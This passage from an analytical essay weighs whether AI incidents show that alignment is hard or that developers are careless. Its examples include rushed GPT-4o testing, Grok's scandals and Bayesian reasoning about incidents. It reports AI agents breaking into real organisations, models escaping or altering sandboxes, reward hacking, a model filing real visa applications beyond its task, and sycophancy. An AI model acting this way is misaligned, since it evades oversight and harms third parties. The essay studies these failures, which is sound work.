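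A longer record can show whether checks shrank as competition grew, but it is easy to misread because a company's size, its customers' demands and its testing tools will have changed over the same years. Comparing developers helps with that problem. If several companies face the same rivals and only one of them has a certain kind of failure, competition can't be the whole explanation.

Each of the other common explanations should also leave its own traces:

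| Explanation | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Competition | Dates move when a rival announces something, and checks get longer when the pressure eases |
| Rapid growth | Staff are stretched everywhere, including in work where the company has no close rival |
| Product metrics | Managers favour whatever raises use or ratings, even with no launch to beat |
| Leadership | Care changes when the people in charge change, or differs sharply from that of rivals under the same pressure |
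| Plain error | Nobody thought of the fault, and a later launch date would not have helped |

Rapid growth seems the best explanation for Uber's removal of the second employee from its test cars, since the company said the change let it run more cars. Reliance on product metrics fits the 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give two examples of plain error. They write that Bing's developers evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and that Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

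These causes often work together. For instance, a company with no competitors has less reason to worry about a small drop in its ratings, so competition can give a product metric more influence on decisions. An observer may only be able to say that competition contributed, without knowing how much.

### The week of testing in May 2024

OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, almost a year before the flattering update. That July, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite employees' complaints. The company sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and one person said,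 "We basically failed at the process."

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the paper that a week had been enough but that the schedule was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the advisory group that reviews the results that it would have little time.

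The fallback makes the launch look less reckless than the story of the party does, because a company that meant to ignore its tests would have little need for a second model. But a fallback only helps if someone has time to understand the test results, and the advisory group had very little. Some employees were dismayed even though they had expected the model to pass, because this was the first big trial of a procedure that OpenAI had presented as rigorous.

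The claim that a rival was responsible comes from lawsuits. None of the evidence above shows it, and the Post's article does not name a rival as the reason for the date. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that complaints filed in November 2025 allege Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered GPT-4o to be launched a day earlier. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed after the death of a 24-year-old, alleges that Altman feared OpenAI was falling behind, "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into a week.

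The two launches fell on consecutive days, which establishes the first part of a dated link. The rest depends on facts that only OpenAI's records could establish. If Altman moved the launch to 13 May to get ahead of Google, the testers lost either two days or most of their schedule, depending on whether the original date was 15 May or late June. The complaint also alleges more than the Post reported. The Post did not say that OpenAI had planned months of tests or that Altman himself had overruled anyone. If the cases reach trial, the lawyers may obtain the messages that would settle the question.

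The effect of the shorter testing is also unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a public summary of the results, rates the model as low risk in three of the four categories of catastrophic danger and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. More time might have changed those ratings, but it probably would not have prevented the harms in the lawsuits. Those harms concern the chatbot's effect on troubled users, and the tests were designed to find other dangers. A critic who blames the harms on the hurried week has to show that OpenAI would have used extra time to test for them.

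The best-supported conclusion is that OpenAI set a release date and made the testing fit it. That reflects poorly on its practice whatever the reason for the date. Competition with Google is a plausible but unproven reason.

### From six months to a few days

Eleven months later the Financial Times published a broader account, which *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups now had "just days" to assess new models, with fewer resources and less thorough methods. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, but testers had only days for a new model called o3. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

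Testers also worried about what OpenAI tested. A developer can find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon by training it further on specialised material and seeing how far it improves. This requires custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had promised such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing unfinished versions of a model, called "checkpoints", and then releasing a later version.

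OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a serious answer, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. But it doesn't address the complaint about biological tests, because OpenAI had not simply made those tests faster. A short automated test also doesn't replace the time people need to notice dangers that no test question covers.

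OpenAI had a comfortable lead when it tested GPT-4, and testing probably did become shorter as others caught up, since so many people described the change. Armstrong and colleagues would predict this pattern. But the size of the fall can't be calculated from these figures, because they measure different things. The six months covers all the testing of one model, the week in 2024 covers a particular set of tests, and the days in 2025 are what some individual testers received.

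One source blamed demand rather than competition. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes a person involved in testing o3 who thought testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. "But because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," this person said, and called the result "reckless". Strong demand would tempt a company to hurry even if it had no competitors, but the temptation would be weaker because customers who had to wait would have nowhere else to go.

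Others did point to competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying of the companies, "they're all in a rush." Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions a former researcher's warning that an arms race could lead to a dangerous dash for AI. These are informed opinions about the industry, but they are weaker evidence of why OpenAI gave o3's testers the number of days it did.

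The Financial Times account is better evidence about competition than the story of May 2024, because it names rivals, draws on more people and describes a change over two years. But it includes no document showing that someone shortened a test because of a competitor.

Comparable figures for later models do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether testing kept getting shorter. In August 2026, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI still had competitors, so competition does not make a delay impossible. But it slowed down after the Hugging Face breach, when continuing as before would also have hurt the company.

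### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have said in writing that rivals can influence their safety requirements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, allows the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

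Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's condition closely resembles the result of the race model, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. The policy is good evidence that the company takes race pressure seriously, since the company gave up a promise that had been part of its reputation. A cynic might reply that Anthropic wanted to drop the promise anyway and used its rivals as an excuse, which could be true even if it also takes race pressure seriously.

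A clause like this does not show that competition caused any particular lapse. OpenAI's conditions require a public announcement, so if the company omits a safeguard without announcing a change, either the clause had nothing to do with the omission or the company broke its own rule. OpenAI also could not have used the clause to excuse the hurried tests of May 2024, because it adopted the clause almost a year later.

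Critics usually see these clauses as the start of a race to the bottom. Armstrong and colleagues mention the same kind of process, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that the clauses may also have a benefit. In their model, the threat that both firms will race later can lead each to hold back now. A company that says it will be careful as long as its rivals are careful is making such a threat.

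The threat works only if rivals can see what the company is doing and believe that it would return to caution if they did. The announcement in OpenAI's clause partly meets the first condition. Neither policy does much about a rival's unreleased models, which other companies cannot inspect. A company that overestimates its rivals' recklessness could lower its safeguards unnecessarily, and the rivals could then use that to justify lowering theirs.

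### Grok

xAI competes with the same companies as OpenAI, but its chatbot Grok has had scandals of a kind that the others have mostly avoided. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X. Around the start of 2026 it produced millions of sexualised edits of people's photographs, including photographs of minors. Users had only to reply to a picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini".

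Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) treats both episodes as signs of technical difficulty. It argues that AI companies have strong reasons to prevent scandals, which are expensive, yet the scandals continue. The article adds that xAI seems to have tried to make Grok reflect Musk's opinions, but the chatbot often did the opposite. It concludes that developers have no reliable way to control what their models do.

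Grok's failure to adopt its owner's opinions supports that conclusion better than the two scandals do. xAI blamed the July posts on a change to the software around the model that exposed Grok to extremist posts and added instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. If that account is right, the company made a bad change and could undo it. Testing the new instructions on hostile posts beforehand would probably have revealed the problem.

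The photographs are even weaker evidence that no technical method existed to prevent the harm. Grok was doing what its users asked, and they asked in plain English. Other companies' image tools already refused, if imperfectly, to undress real people in photographs. Some users would have found ways around such a rule, as they do with every chatbot, but blocking only the obvious requests would have prevented a large share of these images.

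Competition may have contributed to xAI's carelessness, because the company started years after OpenAI and Google and had to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with half its rival's capability takes half as much care. In the experiment on idealised AI races, falling behind also drove unsafe development.

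Leadership explains the pattern at least as well as competition does. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so the permissive image tool looks like a choice rather than the result of a test that xAI ran out of time to do. Offering fewer restrictions can be a way of competing, but it is different from cutting time or care to release first. A pressure that every company feels also can't explain why only one company's chatbot praised Hitler. Blaming the race would require evidence that xAI had planned safeguards and dropped them to meet a deadline.

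### Similar incidents at several companies

Grok stands out from its rivals. The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 raises the opposite problem, because it appeared at several companies within a few months. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Google and Meta had also contributed information to METR's study of 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour.

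When several companies have similar accidents, it is hard to tell whether competition caused them, because every leading developer is competing and there is no comparable developer outside the race to show what would have happened without it. Comparing the same developer at different times is possible but imperfect. OpenAI's training incident in September came after the company had slowed some of its work, so a model could still leave its sandbox when the company was under less time pressure. The escape depended on a configuration mistake, which people can make whether or not they are rushed.

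Similar lapses at several companies could come from a shared contractor rather than from competition. AI companies hire outside firms to build and run some of their tests. If one firm left the same gap in the test environments it built for three clients, and all three failed to check the work, the contractor's one mistake would look like three separate ones. An investigator can test this by finding out who built each environment and whether the agents got out in the same way. Companies could also share a fault by using the same published test or software.

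This explanation is incomplete. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in the company's own internal service, so a contractor that worked for Anthropic, Google or Meta could not have caused that breach. Bad configuration also doesn't explain why an agent goes beyond its task, and an agent that stayed within its task would do no damage even in a badly configured test.

When models from several developers misbehave in similar ways, a shared technical fault is the most convincing explanation. The leading developers all use reinforcement learning, which is prone to reward hacking. If this is the common cause, similar behaviour should appear under different managers and in different test environments, and METR's collection gives some evidence that it does. It should also appear in experiments where nobody is in a hurry, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with rewarded cheating.

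Competition could still explain why companies ran such agents behind weak barriers. Building a properly isolated environment takes engineers away from the next model, and a company with a slight lead may feel it can't spare them. The warning emails at OpenAI fit this explanation. For Anthropic, Google and Meta, the similarity of the incidents is not enough to establish that competition was the reason for the weak barriers. That would require evidence of what each company's staff had asked for and why managers had refused.

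### Whether markets reward care

The argument so far assumes that taking care makes a company fall behind its competitors, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute for much of the economy. They accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, with examples including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. They say these races happened because companies could make other people pay for accidents, while customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was, and that the races ended once regulation made companies bear the costs.

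Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They write that market success was strongly correlated with safety, and they think the relationship was causal.

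The race model can accommodate this. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If customers or regulators reward care, safety lowers the score by less. Suppose a unit of safety lowers it by only half a unit. The second team then has to cut its safety by 0.4 to make up a gap of 0.2, and with an enmity of 1 the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If care raised a company's score, the conflict between safety and winning would disappear.

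Four car companies are a small sample, however, and the fourth, Tesla, does not clearly fit the pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as aggressive and say it remains to be seen how much this will hurt the company. In the other cases, the outcome also depended heavily on events outside the market. A regulator took away Cruise's licence, and Uber's reputation suffered from the Tempe crash. A company that expects such consequences has a reason to be careful, but it will expect them only if it believes that others will trace the harm to its product.

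Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this limit and offer social media as a counterexample. TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop the harms people blamed on those algorithms. When a car hits someone, the cause is usually clear and the company's reputation suffers at once. Proving that a feed harmed somebody's mental health is far harder, and researchers still disagree about whether feeds cause such harm.

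Some chatbot failures are easier than others to trace to the company. Bing's threats and Grok's praise of Hitler spread as screenshots with the company's name attached, and both companies acted quickly. A chatbot's effect on a lonely or delusional user is harder to trace, as with social media, because the conversation is private and the user may already have been ill. Market pressure is even less likely to correct flattery, because users can reward it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

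Narayanan and Kapoor are also less worried about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during tests in which those organisations had not chosen to take part. Few of the developers' customers could have known how well the tests were isolated, so most had no chance to switch to a more careful company beforehand.

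## Revising beliefs about difficulty and about developers

An observer who knows roughly what a developer did, and why, still has to decide how far to change their opinions about how hard alignment is and how careful the developer is. Bayes' rule gives the size of each change.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.75, for example, means odds of 3 to 1. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives for odds, the rule is

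new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the claim. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it looks.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an observer's priors, or starting probabilities, are 0.5 that alignment is hard and 0.5 that a certain developer is careless. The observer treats the two as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Each of the four combinations of hard or easy alignment and a careless or careful developer then has a probability of 0.25. The observer also estimates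 how likely each combination is to produce an incident in a given year.

| Combination | Probability before | Chance of an incident | Product | Probability after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, careful developer | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| Easy problem, careless developer | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.1000 | 0.26 |
| Hard problem, careful developer | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.1000 | 0.26 |
| Hard problem, careless developer | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.1750 | 0.45 |

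The products add up to 0.3875, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The two "hard" rows in that column add up to 0.71, so the incident raises the probability of a hard problem from 0.50 to 0.71. The odds rule gives the same answer. An incident has an average chance of 0.55 if the problem is hard and 0.225 if it is easy, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. The probability that the developer is careless also rises to 0.71, because this example uses the same numbers for both causes.

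Now suppose an investigation shows the developer was careless. Only the two "careless" rows remain, and the probability of a hard problem falls to 0.70 / (0.40 + 0.70), or 0.64. If the investigation instead shows the developer was careful, it rises to 0.40 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.89.

The fall from 0.71 to 0.64 is an example of explaining away, in which confirming one cause of an event makes another possible cause less likely. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) illustrate this in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*. A man starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, and he may have a cold or be allergic to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat, so a cold becomes less likely. Then he hears a small dog bark. The dog could have left the prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again.

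In the argument about Bing's chatbot, Gwern's guess that Microsoft had not done the training corresponds to the paw prints, and proof that Microsoft had done it would correspond to the dog's bark.

When people learn that one possible cause of an event was present, they usually lower their estimate of the other cause's probability, but by less than they should. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) notes this pattern in earlier experiments. Someone alarmed by an incident may therefore stay too worried about technical difficulty after learning that the developer skipped the obvious tests.

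A developer's carelessness can cancel all of the evidence of difficulty or only part of it. In the example it cancels part, because a careless developer still fails more often on a hard problem (0.70) than on an easy one (0.40). If a careless developer's chance of failing on an easy problem were also 0.70, the likelihood ratio would be 0.70 / 0.70, or 1, and the probability of a hard problem would return to 0.50 once the observer learned of the carelessness. These numbers suit a failure that the skipped check would certainly have prevented, while the original numbers suit one that the check might have missed.

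### The effect on overall risk

An incident can make the future look more dangerous even if it doesn't change the observer's opinion about difficulty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an eventual catastrophe is 0.01 with an easy problem and a careful developer, 0.10 with an easy problem and a careless one, 0.30 with a hard problem and a careful one, and 0.80 with a hard problem and a careless one. Before the incident, the four combinations are equally likely, so the overall risk is the average of the four figures, about 0.30.

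In the version of the example where carelessness fully explains the incident, the observer's probability that the problem is hard returns to 0.50, but the observer now knows that the developer is careless. The risk is therefore the average of 0.10 and 0.80, which is 0.45. It has risen by half, entirely because of what the observer learned about the developer.

Learning that a careful developer has failed raises the probability of a hard problem to 0.89 but slightly lowers the overall risk, to 0.27. With these numbers, the reassurance about the developer slightly outweighs the evidence that the problem is hard. An observer who already knew the developer was careful would have started at a risk of 0.155, so for that person the incident raises the risk.

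The calculation assumes that a developer who is careless now will still be careless when its systems could cause a catastrophe, which is open to dispute.

### When difficulty and care are connected

Explaining away doesn't happen with every pair of causes. Henrion and Druzdzel proved that, for two independent causes, it happens exactly when

P(both) × P(neither) < P(first only) × P(second only)

where each P is the chance of the event with those causes present. In the example, 0.70 × 0.05 is 0.035 and 0.40 × 0.40 is 0.16, so the condition holds. It fails when an event needs both causes together. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is a fire, which needs something flammable and something to ignite it. If someone sees smoke and then finds fuel, a spark becomes more likely.

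The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the fire more than the sneeze, because it needed both agents that were inclined to cheat and staff who failed to stop them. Suppose the chance of such a breach is 0.05 with neither cause, 0.10 with either one alone and 0.70 with both. The breach would then raise the probability that the technical problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.84, and learning that the developer was careless would raise it further, to 0.88. Anyone who dismisses the agents' behaviour because OpenAI ignored its alarms is treating the breach like the sneeze, as if finding one cause made the other less likely.

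The assumption that difficulty and care start out independent may also fail. If alignment is hard, adequate care takes longer and costs more, so a developer under pressure is more likely to fall short of it. Suppose a developer has a 70 per cent chance of being careless if the problem is hard but only 30 per cent if it is easy. With the original incident chances, an incident raises the probability of a hard problem to 0.80, and learning that the developer was careless leaves it at 0.80. Carelessness partly explains the incident, which makes a hard problem less likely, but it is also evidence of a hard problem, and here the two effects cancel out. Cruz and colleagues describe a stronger case, in which two kinds of mosquito rarely bite but almost always bite together, so finding one kind of bite makes the other more likely.

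The opposite connection is also possible, because a developer that believes its problem is hard may take more care. If the two percentages are reversed, learning after an incident that the developer was careless lowers the probability of a hard problem to 0.43, below its starting value. It is unclear which connection is stronger among AI companies.

An unknown third cause can have a similar effect. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) gives an example with three possible causes of the same event. Learning of the first cause makes the second less likely if people know whether the third was present, but can make it more likely if they don't. An outsider who doesn't know whether a contractor built a faulty test environment may be in that position.

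### Counting one cause several times

Three incidents are much stronger evidence than one if the three developers failed for unrelated reasons. The observer can then multiply the likelihood ratios (2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4), which brings the probability that the problem is hard to 0.94. But if one contractor's mistake caused all three failures, they count roughly as a single incident, and the probability should stay near 0.71.

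This mistake is easy to make with databases built from news reports, because one event can produce dozens of articles. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

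Other collections undercount instead. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, records a malware campaign once, however many victims it had. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, assigns each incident one main type of failure and leaves out the contributing ones, so its counts can't show how often technical difficulty and carelessness occurred together.

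### Failures that nobody reports

Observers learn only about incidents that someone notices and publishes. Near misses, or failures stopped before they do harm, are especially likely to go unreported. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation, where staff have long been able to report near misses confidentially, with medical AI and content moderation, where reporting is less standardised.

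For AI agents, the gap between the incidents that occur and those that are reported can be large. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The count before July was low partly because nobody was looking. Even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

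User reports are also incomplete. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched X for reports of AI systems deceiving or working against their users, warns that people tend to post only dramatic cases. Confidentiality rules may also prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts.

Missing reports matter most when the developer's care affects which incidents become public. Suppose, in the original example, that a careful developer finds and discloses 80 per cent of its incidents and a careless one 20 per cent. If the problem is easy, the chance of a public report is then 0.04 for a careful developer and 0.08 for a careless one. If the problem is hard, the chances are 0.32 and 0.14. A report still makes a hard problem more likely, at 0.79, but it lowers the probability that the developer is careless from 0.50 to 0.38. The absence of a report slightly raises that probability.

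This reversal applies to failures in a company's own tests, which outsiders would not otherwise see, but not to the Tempe crash, which the public would have heard about whatever Uber did.

Rankings of companies by number of incidents are therefore poor evidence of carelessness. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that its counts depend on who publishes, that people seldom report safeguards that worked, and that none of its figures measures a vendor's risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares incidents with companies' financial filings. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent, but cautions that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

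### More use, more incidents

The number of incidents also depends on how much people use a system. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent.

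These figures are rough because the researchers had to apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for error, they estimated a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had not, and about a 10 per cent probability that harm per conversation had grown. The OECD's entries alone, which rose almost tenfold, would have given a very different impression.

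Public attention distorts the trend further. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that incidents get more coverage when AI is in the news, which makes growing use look more harmful than it is. Later, as the systems become ordinary, newspapers may stop covering their routine failures. According to the paper, underreporting is probably the much larger effect.

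When an AI system is used enough, the mere fact that an incident happened provides almost no evidence. If each test of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 63 per cent over 1,000 tests and more than 99.99 per cent over 10,000. At that scale, nearly every developer will have an incident, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Observers need to know how often incidents happened and how serious they were.

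There is reason for caution about the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside specialists were reviewing by October 2026. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report, many came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the companies run hundreds of thousands of such tests. In one set of tests run without the usual safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox or change the sandbox's settings in 1.5 per cent of runs. Over 200,000 runs, that rate would produce 3,000 incidents. Anthropic rated all the cases it found as minor because the model changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

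A rate measured under unusual conditions can also mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that this is not a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

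### How starting opinions decide who gets the blame

Two people can accept all the chances in the example and still disagree about what caused an incident. Suppose that an optimist starts with a probability of 0.10 that the problem is hard and a pessimist with 0.90, and that both think the developer is as likely to be careless as careful. After an incident, the optimist's probability of a hard problem rises to 0.21, and the optimist's probability of a careless developer rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The pessimist ends at 0.96 for a hard problem and 0.65 for a careless developer, and so blames the developer less than the optimist does.

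Trust in the developer matters in the same way. If two people both start with a 0.50 probability that the problem is hard, the incident should raise it to 0.83 for the one who gave carelessness a 0.10 chance, but only to 0.65 for the one who gave carelessness a 0.90 chance.

The psychologist Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that the optimist's response can be entirely rational, even if it looks like making excuses, because a person with good reasons for a central belief should first suspect the less certain assumptions around it. When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, and observers soon found Neptune with a telescope. One of those astronomers, Urbain Le Verrier, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist and Newton's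 theory was wrong.

Someone who thinks alignment is easy may be right to suggest that a developer's carelessness caused an incident, but they need evidence of it from test records, dates or messages. If investigators repeatedly find that the developer was careful, that person should become less confident that alignment is easy.

### What would count as strong evidence

The best evidence of technical difficulty is a failure that happens even though the developer ran every known check and acted on the results. In the example, an incident at a developer known to be careful has a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.40 / 0.05) in favour of a hard problem, compared with 1.75 at one known to be careless. An observer who ends up only 80 per cent sure that the developer was careful should put the probability of a hard problem at 0.84, instead of the 0.89 that would apply if they were certain.

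The observer also has to decide what counts as careful before looking at the outcome. If developers count as careless whenever they haven't run every imaginable test, no careful developer can ever fail, and no incident can be evidence that alignment is hard.

Few incidents so far meet this standard. Sycophancy comes closest, because it persists in models from many companies even though several developers knew about it and tried to remove it. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox in September 2026 is weaker evidence, because it depended on a configuration mistake.

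Good practice is most visible when a developer catches a fault and discloses it before anyone is harmed. If a careful developer would do this 60 per cent of the time and a careless one 10 per cent (also invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 6, and an observer who began at even odds should now put the probability that the developer is careful at 0.86. The fault itself is still some evidence that the problem is hard.

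An episode at Anthropic partly fits. In October 2026 the company disclosed that a model it was testing had been asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, because outsiders might never have traced the forms to its model. But the August applications suggest that Anthropic either had not noticed the ones in May or had not fixed the cause.

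Disclosure may show less about a developer's care as governments begin to demand it. Days after Anthropic's announcement, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. If developers comply, observers will have a more complete count of incidents, but a report will no longer show that a company chose to be open. Observers will then learn more from how quickly the company found the fault and whether its fix lasted.

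## Whether present carelessness predicts conduct when more is at stake

After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, people often conclude that a developer that skips cheap checks today will mishandle a harder and more dangerous problem later. The invented figures for the risk of catastrophe, 0.45 with a careless developer and 0.155 with a careful one, take this for granted. If a careless developer has a probability *r* of becoming careful in time, its risk is

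0.45 × (1 − *r*) + 0.155 × *r*

With no chance of reform, the risk stays at 0.45. An even chance of reform lowers it to about 0.30, its level before the incident, and an 80 per cent chance lowers it to about 0.21. Two observers can therefore agree that a developer is careless now but disagree about whether that matters much. A careful developer may also start cutting corners once a rival catches up.

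### Failing at an easy version of the problem

Evan Hubinger, who collected Bing's threats in 2023, later led an alignment team at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale, which compares the difficulty of aligning AI to that of feats such as building the steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine, developers just have to train away faults they can easily detect, such as reward hacking. Hubinger thinks they are "very much up to that challenge". He accepts that they could still fail, which he says would be particularly embarrassing, but he doesn't expect them to.

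Hubinger worries about harder cases. People can still read what a current model has done and see what is wrong with it, but he expects them to lose that ability once models do work too complex for a person to follow. He also expects models to get better at hiding bad aims. He is most concerned about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because gathering money and influence helps a model succeed at them. In early 2024 he had put the chance of this kind of training causing a catastrophe at 20 to 25 per cent, and by his account developers had barely begun it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet.

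Hubinger's argument is mostly about technical difficulty. He mentions developers' conduct mainly when he warns that a race might leave too little time for the AI systems he hopes will do much of the research.

One critic replied that developers could fail even in the steam-engine case, in two ways. In the first, a developer aligns one model and then builds a far more capable one that the old techniques don't work on. Some tinkering would fix the faults, but the new model passes the tests and escapes before anyone tries. In the second, the developer knows how to align its system but skips the work because its chief executive fears a rival or wants power. The critic thought no leading company had credibly shown that it would behave better than this.

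If techniques stop working on stronger models and the new faults are hard to detect, as in the first story, alignment is harder than in the steam-engine case. The second story depends entirely on developer practice.

Events in 2026 tested part of Hubinger's claim. He had given reward hacking as an example of an easy problem, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote out their plans where a monitor could have read them, but OpenAI wasn't running one. Anthropic misconfigured its tests. Both companies failed for a time at something Hubinger expected developers to manage. But the failures were survivable and both companies began repairs, so he may still be right about the eventual outcome. The critic argued that with a much more capable system, there might be no time for repairs.

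### How a known fault becomes normal

There are three reasons to expect carelessness to continue. A company that shortens a test to meet a release date will still have release dates when its models are more dangerous, and it may have less time for testing if there is more to gain or its rivals are closer. Organisations also get used to their own lapses. Diane Vaughan's research on NASA is the best-known account of how this happens.

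On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at the company overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C).

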